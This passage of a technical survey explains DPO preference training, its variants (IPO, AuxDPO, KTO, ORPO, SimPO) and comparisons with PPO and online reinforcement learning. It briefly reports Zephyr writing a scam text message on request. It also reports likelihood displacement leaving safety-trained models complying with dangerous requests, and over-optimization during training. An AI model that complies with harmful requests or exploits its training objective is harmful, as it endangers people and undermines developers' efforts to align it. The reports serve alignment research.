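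The team then had both Reddit models summarize news articles without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. DPO had not used the additional unlabeled Reddit posts available to PPO, so the result was some evidence that it could generalize without them.

The dialogue experiment provides no real comparison between DPO and PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. For PPO they tried a public model trained on the same data, but they couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. They used best-of-128 sampling instead, as a rough stand-in for a good PPO model. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better, with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer.

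GPT-4, the judge in this experiment, made some odd mistakes. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the dataset's preferred answer was "11". The DPO model correctly answered nine, but added a rambling explanation of an "arithmetic-prefix method" that it had made up. GPT-4 chose "11", calling it direct and accurate.

The team tested DPO only on models with up to 6 billion parameters and left much larger ones to later work. They also noticed that the dialogue model got slightly worse late in training and wondered whether this was over-optimization, which later research confirmed can happen with DPO. The experiments showed that DPO was practical and at least competitive with the PPO runs the team tested. From 2024, researchers studied how it compares with carefully tuned PPO.

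### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

DPO made preference training affordable for small teams, but they still needed comparisons between model responses to train on. Most public datasets of human preferences were small or covered only a few tasks. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to build a larger and more varied preference dataset.

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, each answered by four models chosen at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4 and included several sizes of the same model, so that no writing style would always go with good or bad answers. GPT-4 read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. The dataset yields about 340,000 comparisons.

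In a check on 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three test sets, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with one another. It agreed with the majority of three judges 68.6% of the time. These rates look low partly because judges could also declare a tie, so random answers would agree only a third of the time.

Cui and colleagues used the data in the older way, to train a reward model and then a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face combined it with DPO in *Zephyr* (2023). They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then turned each set of four UltraFeedback answers into one comparison, with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. They picked at random, instead of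 always taking the worst answer, to make the comparisons more varied and harder.

Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage took 7,680 GPU-hours (320 GPU-days) for a model of similar size. The hardware and data were different, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much compute DPO saved.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and Llama 2-Chat 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at math and coding.

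Tunstall and colleagues tested what each stage contributed, using one pass through each dataset.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

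DPO alone did badly because the model never learned the chat format. After answering a question, it kept printing the markers that separate turns in a conversation. With supervised fine-tuning first, DPO raised the MT-Bench score, but its gain on AlpacaEval was less than half a point and well within the margin of error. The final Zephyr model was trained on the full set of comparisons three times. By then it ranked every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its benchmark scores had improved.

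Training the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers made it worse, while training it on comparisons between those answers and others made it better. This seems to conflict with Sharma, Keh and colleagues' finding that imitating GPT-4 works as well as learning from its judgments. But many of the best UltraFeedback answers came from models much weaker than GPT-4, so they were less useful to imitate.

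GPT-4 both labeled Zephyr's training data and graded its answers, so the benchmarks partly measure how well Zephyr learned GPT-4's preferences, a limitation Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged. They trained Zephyr only to be helpful. When asked for a scam text message, it wrote one about winning an iPhone, with a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

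## Departures of DPO from its derivation, and its variants, 2023–2026

The proof that DPO finds the same policy as ideal RLHF assumes that the labels show how often people would choose each answer, that the comparisons cover the possible answers, and that the network can represent any policy. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Researchers have traced several of DPO's failures to violations of these assumptions and proposed many modified losses in response.

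### Labels that look unanimous

Most preference datasets contain one label per comparison, so every comparison looks unanimous. In the three-answer example used to derive DPO, training stopped because 12% of the votes between A and C went to A. If the dataset contains only one vote, for C, no vote for A offsets it, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between C's and A's implicit rewards grows. Raising β doesn't help, because no finite gap minimizes the loss at any β. A reward model trained on the same label has no natural stopping point either, but its training ends with finite scores, and RLHF then applies the KL penalty separately.

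*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a theoretical comparison from 2026, presents identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy for this kind of overfitting. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023. As Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, it replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the chance that an answer would beat one drawn at random from the reference model. That chance lies between 0 and 1, so even a unanimous vote can't justify an unlimited change in the policy. The resulting loss is

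loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )², where h = log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

In the same notation, DPO's loss is −log σ(βh). The table shows the value of h at which training on a single pair of answers would settle with β = 0.1.

| Share of judges who prefer the first answer | h under DPO | h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
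| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

When raters unanimously prefer the first answer, IPO stops raising its odds against the second once the policy has multiplied them by e⁵, or about 150. IPO changes the policy much less than DPO does at the same β, so comparing the two methods at equal β gives only weak evidence of which is better.

Overfitting to the labels isn't always harmful, as Zephyr's improving benchmark scores showed.

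Hu and colleagues object to both losses for a different reason. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and the reference model already writes A 73% of the time and B 27%. If the goal is to match people's preferences in proportion, the model needs no change. But DPO with β at 1 multiplies A's odds by e, which raises its probability to 88%. Hu and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a loss of this family improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. They designed the EXPO family of losses to avoid this, and it achieved higher win rates than DPO-based methods in their tests. Perfect RLHF would make the same change in the example, so the problem lies in the objective that DPO inherited from RLHF.

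### Chosen answers that become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call a drop in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement."

In an invented example, a user asks for something dangerous, and the model can refuse politely, refuse curtly or comply. The developer wants politer refusals, so the polite refusal is the chosen answer. Suppose training can change only one weight, and lowering it by 1 reduces the polite refusal's raw score by 1 and the curt refusal's by 2, but raises the score for complying by 1.

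| | Reference model | After lowering the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Complying | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| DPO loss (β = 1) | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The loss has more than halved, and the model now complies more than half the time. The comparison included no compliant response, so the loss did not prevent this.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in real language models. When the team trained models to refuse unsafe prompts, probability could move from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning, which made the models less safe. The cause was similarity between the chosen and rejected answers. When both are refusals, they use much the same internal features of the network, so an update that suppresses the rejected answer tends to suppress the chosen one too.

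Razin and colleagues turned this explanation into a measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the network's internal representations of the two answers. Removing pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of safety. This remedy requires no change to DPO, but it discards comparisons between similar answers, which may be the ones that teach fine distinctions. Pal and colleagues (2024) instead modified the loss in a variant called DPOP, which adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

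DPO can meet its target even when an answer's probability falls. In the derivation's example, the optimal policy made answer B slightly less likely because answer C was better. The harm from such a fall depends on which answers gain the probability.

### A network that cannot represent every policy

DPO's derivation assumes that training can set each answer's probability independently. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that this can make DPO worse than no training, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

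In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ favors answer 1, and lowering it favors answer 2, which has the highest reward.

Suppose β is 10 and nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Answer 1 is worth 1 point more than answer 3, so DPO fits a policy whose implicit rewards for the two answers differ by 1. That difference is β × θ, which gives θ = 0.1. This change also makes answer 2 less likely, but the few comparisons involving it have almost no weight in the loss.

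Maximizing the true reward with the same KL penalty moves θ the other way. At the starting point, raising θ shifts probability from answer 2 to answer 1, which lowers the average reward, so the best θ is about −0.05.

| | True reward | Start (θ = 0) | DPO (θ = 0.1) | Reward maximization (θ = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.317 |
| Answer 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.301 | 0.350 |
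| Answer 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.333 |
| Average reward | | 2.000 | 1.968 | 2.017 |

DPO's result depends on which answers the developer compared. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ would settle at about −0.04, close to the best value. If nearly all the comparisons were between answers 2 and 3, θ would settle at about −0.2, in the right direction but four times too far. A separate reward model with an independent score for each answer could learn all three rewards from any of these mixtures, provided each pair appeared often enough. Reinforcement learning would then use all three.

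Gopalan and colleagues describe this as more extreme than likelihood displacement, because the best answer loses probability while a worse one gains it. The reference model gives every answer a one-in-three chance, so the failure does not come from missing data, as it does in a counterexample by Xu and colleagues.

Still, the example is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. A policy with one weight can satisfy very few comparisons at once, whereas Zephyr's 7 billion weights could satisfy every comparison in its training set. The theory also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point, while developers often use values around 0.1.

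### Extra variables in AuxDPO

The remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives every answer in the training data an adjustable number δ, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy can't express:

loss = −log σ( r̂(chosen) + δ(chosen) − r̂(rejected) − δ(rejected) ) + λ × ‖ average of δ(y) × ∇log π_ref(y) ‖²

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, as before. If δ were unrestricted, it could fit all the labels by itself and the policy would learn nothing. The second term therefore penalizes any pattern of δ that would change how reward maximization moves the policy's weights, at least near the starting point.

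In the three-answer example, this penalty is zero when answers 1 and 2 have the same δ. Setting both to 1.5, the third to 0 and θ to −0.05 reproduces all three reward differences exactly. For answers 1 and 3, the implicit rewards differ by −0.5 and the δ values by 1.5, which sum to the true difference of 1. Because this solution fits every comparison, the result no longer depends on which pairs were most common.

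The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. In one test they trained it on UltraFeedback, and in the other on pairs of right and wrong options from a separate part of MMLU-Pro.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

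A wider test on three models measured how often each model gave the better answer a higher score. AuxDPO improved this accuracy the most in nearly every case. When the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by about 18%.

The team that designed AuxDPO reported these large gains, using tests with known answers or fixed pairs. The tests don't show whether people would prefer AuxDPO's open-ended answers, or how much of the gain came from correcting the failure in the example, since the extra variables could have helped in other ways.

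### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO over-optimizes much as RLHF does. Like RLHF's reward model, DPO's implicit reward is learned from a limited set of comparisons. Each update that improves the fit to those comparisons also changes the policy everywhere else, as in the refusal example, where the loss fell while the model became more dangerous.

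Measuring how accurately the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs may not reveal the problem. A model that has learned to rank polite refusals above curt ones will pass this test even if it now usually complies. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, used this accuracy to choose settings for models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was always highest at the smallest β they tried, 0.01, the setting that restrains a DPO policy least.

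They therefore also trained models at larger values of β and, over five passes through the data, tracked the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their loss, MMPO, includes a term that raises the likelihood of both answers in a pair, but raises the chosen one's more. They report that MMPO was less sensitive to β than DPO and preserved general abilities better.

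### KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Other variants mainly make DPO easier to use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 guide to the field, summarizes three of the best known, all from 2024.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's reference point, z, is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall, measured by the KL divergence and multiplied by β. The losses are

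good answer: λ_w × ( 1 − σ( r̂ − z ) )

bad answer: λ_l × ( 1 − σ( z − r̂ ) )

Training therefore pushes a good answer's implicit reward above z and a bad answer's below it. As *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, this leaves β and the two weights to tune. The weights are useful when one label is much more common than the other. If users give nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, a developer can raise λ_l so that the bad answers still influence training.

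Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model:

loss = −log π(chosen) − λ × log σ( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) )

The first term is the usual imitation loss. In the second term, the odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If p is 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, and the second term is 0.22 × λ. The imitation term directly raises the chosen answer's probability, which works against likelihood displacement.

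Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model and compares the average log probability per token:

loss = −log σ( β × average log π(chosen) − β × average log π(rejected) − γ )

DPO sums log-ratios over a whole answer, so a 400-token answer can gain as much implicit reward as a 100-token one with a quarter of the change per token. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage. The margin γ sets how far the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's.

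Removing the reference model saves memory and computation but also removes the explicit comparison with the starting model. SimPO therefore relies on β, γ and the length of training to limit how far the policy moves.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Papers proposing these variants usually reported better results than DPO, but the papers differed in their models, data and amount of tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses using the same starting models and tuned each over at least six values of β and four learning rates. They fine-tuned Llama models on the UltraChat conversations and then trained them on UltraFeedback's comparisons. They also ran a simpler test on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's project.

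Researchers divided the losses into two groups. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Pointwise losses separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's. The researchers used GPT models to evaluate the results.

| Loss | Type | ArenaHard win rate, 8B model | Reddit win rate, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | | 2.6% | 35.6% |
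| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 87.2% |

The results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, have margins of error of nearly 2 points, so the small lead of SimPO and ORPO over DPO could be due to chance. On Reddit, almost every method did equally well. Training with any of these losses improved the model far more than switching from one pairwise loss to another did.

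The table shows a modified version of ORPO, to which Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β and a separate supervised stage, and from whose loss they removed the imitation term. In a related experiment that used only UltraFeedback, the original ORPO won 14.8% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.1% for the two-stage version and 23.4% for DPO. Combining two stages into one, ORPO's main convenience, therefore lowered its performance substantially.

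With the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on all the main measures. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so complete separation in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in 70. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same pattern, but results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't affect their ranking. If they are right, keeping the chosen answer's probability high has a drawback, because Cal-DPO does so by giving each answer its own target, and it performed worse than plain DPO. The comparison didn't include KTO or DPOP.

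Reference models seemed to help when supervised training was short. With 1–5% of the UltraChat data, DPO and IPO did better than most methods, including SimPO and ORPO. With 5–10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data performance.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested DPO and 19 variants on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Li trained the model five times with each method, using comparisons of its own solutions to grade-school math problems. Models trained with DPO answered 49.8% of the test problems correctly. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, and SimPO lowest, at 38.2%. After correcting for multiple statistical tests, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO significantly worse.

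This is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. DPO's accuracy varied so much between runs that a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significantly better. A bug also gave the runs the same data order regardless of random seed, so they were not fully independent. Li fixed the bug and retrained five of the main methods, and the overall ranking held.

Li also used fixed settings instead of tuning each variant. For SimPO, β was 0.1 and γ was 0.5, so the chosen answer reaches the margin only when its average log probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by 5, which makes its tokens typically about 150 times as likely. Until then, the loss pushes almost as hard on pairs the model already ranks correctly as on pairs it ranks incorrectly. SimPO's poor result may therefore reflect these settings more than the method.

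With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the order changed.

| Method | 1.5B model, after the fix | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Li trained the larger model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA and full training gave similar results on a 3-billion-parameter model, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal. Part of the reversal came from formatting, because the strict scoring counted correct solutions as wrong if they were in the wrong format, and SimPO followed the required format best at 7 billion parameters.

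Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 percentage point, although the scores of models trained with the four preference losses differ by up to 5.6 points at 7 billion parameters. The differences were much smaller outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

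## DPO against online reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

The DPO variants all learn from a fixed set of comparisons, and with careful tuning the choice among them makes little difference. A bigger question is whether a fixed set is enough. PPO differs from DPO in using a separate reward model, updating the policy by a different rule, and learning from answers the policy has just written. If PPO produces a better model, any of these differences could be the reason.

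### An answer that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO when DPO models often did best on academic benchmarks. They proved that any policy PPO can find from a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, so DPO can exploit the same errors. But PPO can't find every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Their counterexample is a prompt with three possible answers and only one comparison, in which A is preferred to B.

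| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF's best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the rejected response, B, has zero probability, wherever the rest of the probability goes. DPO can therefore assign probability to a response, C, that the reference model would never produce. The optimal RLHF policy gives C zero probability, because it only rescales the reference model's probabilities.

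No real language model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose C starts with a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1. A policy that writes C 90% of the time then incurs a KL penalty of about 1.4 points for each C (0.1 × ln 900,000). This discourages C but doesn't rule it out, as a starting probability of zero would. The reward model wasn't trained on comparisons that include C either, and if it scores C 1.3 points above A, RLHF's best policy writes the two equally often. PPO's protection is therefore only partial, and it comes from applying the penalty to the answers the policy writes, while the DPO loss covers only the answers in the dataset.

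The counterexample also shows only what the DPO loss allows. If each answer had its own adjustable score, training on this pair would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so C would become less likely. C can become more likely only if the answers share weights, as they do in the networks that show likelihood displacement. Xu and colleagues saw a mild version of this in small networks with eight prompts and eight answers, where DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

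### Settings that decide whether PPO works

Xu and colleagues then looked for the settings PPO needs. They tested PPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases. Each row below adds one change to the row above it. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model not used in training, and the other columns give the share of APPS problems where at least one of five programs passed the tests.

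| | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Normalizing the advantages puts them on a common scale before each update. The last change replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights, so that the penalty doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point on hard problems. These settings barely affected dialogue, but on code, basic PPO ruined the model, while PPO with these settings clearly improved it. Testing only the basic version would have made PPO look worse than no reinforcement learning.

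In dialogue, PPO's lead over DPO was modest. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer for 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's for 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Human raters gave a similar result, 45% to 29%.

The gap was larger on code. CodeContest, which contains harder programming problems, measures the share of problems solved when the model writes 1,000 programs for each and submits ten that pass the public tests.

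| | APPS introductory, 7B | APPS introductory, 34B | CodeContest, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | | | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

Every method used test cases to judge whether programs were correct, so a better reward model can't explain PPO's lead. But the DPO runs were a poor test of the loss itself. On CodeContest, DPO trained on programs from the dataset and produced meaningless fragments, which suggests that the run failed. On APPS, iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem and used a correct one from the dataset when all five failed, so some of the chosen programs were not the model's own. At 7 billion parameters, PPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

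DPO's results also worsened more than PPO's when the model and the comparisons came from different sources. The team took a Llama 2 model tuned on Alpaca's data and trained it on SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety and helpfulness. After DPO, 55% of the model's answers were safe, or 72% if the model had first learned to imitate the dataset's safe answers. With PPO, over 99% were safe from either starting point.

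### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of the choice of algorithm with the effects of a developer's other choices. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks before preference training.

The choice of data mattered most. Average scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The 2024 Chatbot Arena data, in which volunteers compared chatbots, gave the lowest average and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. UltraFeedback gave the highest when each answer's four ratings were averaged. Preference training mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following, while factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point of one another.

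The team then trained PPO and DPO on the same comparisons from five of the datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.7 points on average. The two best data sources, UltraFeedback and Nectar, differed by 1.8 points, so the choice of data mattered more than the algorithm even between good datasets. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes almost entirely from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, which reduced safety less under PPO than under DPO.

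Better reward models had little effect on the average score. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on grade-school math rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. Changing the PPO prompts helped only when the new prompts matched a particular target, such as math.

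Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model, but their results show that a team with limited time should improve its preference data first. The experiment can't establish why PPO won, because PPO used both a reward model and answers newly generated during training.

### Ranking answers and writing them

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that online training, which uses fresh answers from the model, clearly outperformed offline training. Neither the quality of the offline data nor its coverage of possible answers could explain the gap on its own. Policies trained offline were better at picking the preferred answer from a pair, but those trained online wrote better answers. This fits the DPO loss, which trains a policy to rank answers on the assumption that it will then write better ones.

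*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) attributes the benefits of two techniques to the same effect. The techniques are training on answers sampled from the current policy and using "negative gradients", which lower the probability of bad answers. Both make training mode-seeking, meaning that the policy concentrates its probability on some good answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Offline DPO gets negative gradients from its rejected answers but does not sample new ones, while imitation does neither.

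### A reward model that adds no information

The reason fresh answers help is less obvious than it seems. When a team trains a reward model on a dataset and uses it to score new answers, all of the model's information about people's preferences comes from that dataset. Swamy and colleagues point out that passing data through a reward model can lose information but can't add any, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. Sampling from the policy can't add any either.

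They also proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds no matter how few comparisons there are or how poorly they cover the possible answers. A related result applies to SPIN, which treats a demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In a simplified version of SPIN, the average update is provably identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's newly generated answers contribute nothing in this version because no judge distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

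Two standard arguments for online reinforcement learning are inconclusive for language models. A language model can't delete a token it has written, which weakens the argument that an agent trained online learns to recover from its own mistakes. The second argument is that a reward is simpler than the behavior it produces, but developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy.

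Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods in controlled experiments on Reddit summaries. They trained every policy with the DPO loss, which ruled out PPO's update rule as the cause, and started the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy, adding a single layer. Their evidence suggested that none of three explanations fully accounts for the advantage: that online methods stay closer to the reference model, that fresh samples make the optimization easier, or that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data.

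The explanation that held up best was the generation-verification gap, in which judging an output is easier to learn than producing one. Suppose people prefer sentences of exactly seven words. A reward model only has to learn to count, while a policy has to learn to plan seven-word sentences on every subject. A few hundred comparisons might be enough to teach counting but not planning. Reinforcement learning can then use the counting rule to train the policy on as many new sentences as the developer has the compute to generate. On this account, the reward model narrows the search to policies that do well by a simple rule, even though a network of the same size could represent far more complicated ones.

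If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. The claim is also about how easily networks learn, so it rests on experiments, unlike the equivalence theorem.

### DPO in a loop

Developers can train with DPO on newly generated answers and use a reward model without adopting PPO. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a reward model or other judge scores them. Developers pair the best answer with the worst and update the policy with the usual DPO loss. The updated policy then generates the next set of answers.

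If four answers score 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, the first becomes the chosen answer and the last the rejected one. For math problems, an answer checker can replace the judge, and the trainer pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. The trainer has to skip any problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong. If the policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will produce a usable pair only about a third of the time.

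The loop can repair failures that offline DPO can't detect. If the model in the earlier refusal example starts to comply with dangerous requests, the judge can mark its new compliant answers as worse. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, three rounds of iterative DPO raised the share of safe answers to 99.9%, though PPO's answers were much more helpful.

Iterative DPO usually means training in a few long rounds, while online DPO samples from the latest policy at every update. Many schedules fall between the two.

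### Offline, semi-online and online training

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) varied how often they copied the trained weights to the model that writes the answers. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and copied the weights every s updates, with s = 1 for online DPO. Offline DPO never copies them, so all its answers come from the starting model. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

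For math, an automatic checker compared final answers with known ones. For general requests, the team used 1,000 real user prompts and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o judged the results in the last two columns, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
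| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | | | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's gain on math and about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. Both used the same loss and the same source of labels, so the difference comes mainly from how recent the answers were. For math, answers from a policy up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones. Switching from online DPO to GRPO had little effect on math and mixed effects on the other tests.

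This doesn't contradict the information-theoretic argument. The checker had the correct answers, and the reward model had learned from other people's comparisons, so each label on a new answer could add information that the starting data lacked. Swamy and colleagues studied the harder case, where the reward model learns only from the data DPO has.

Online DPO sometimes diverged suddenly, and its math answers could collapse to very short ones unless the team also updated the reference model. Answers grew longer in training with the reward model, so the team chose the final versions by a length-adjusted score. Online DPO on the general requests alone lowered the Math500 score from the starting model's 47.4 to 35.0. The study covers one starting model, and its repeated tests measure variation between sampled answers, not between training runs.

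### Closing the gap without new answers

If part of online reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the reward model, offline DPO should also benefit from using one. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons as DPO and evaluated both against the "gold" reward model that had labelled those comparisons. The separate model estimated the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers.

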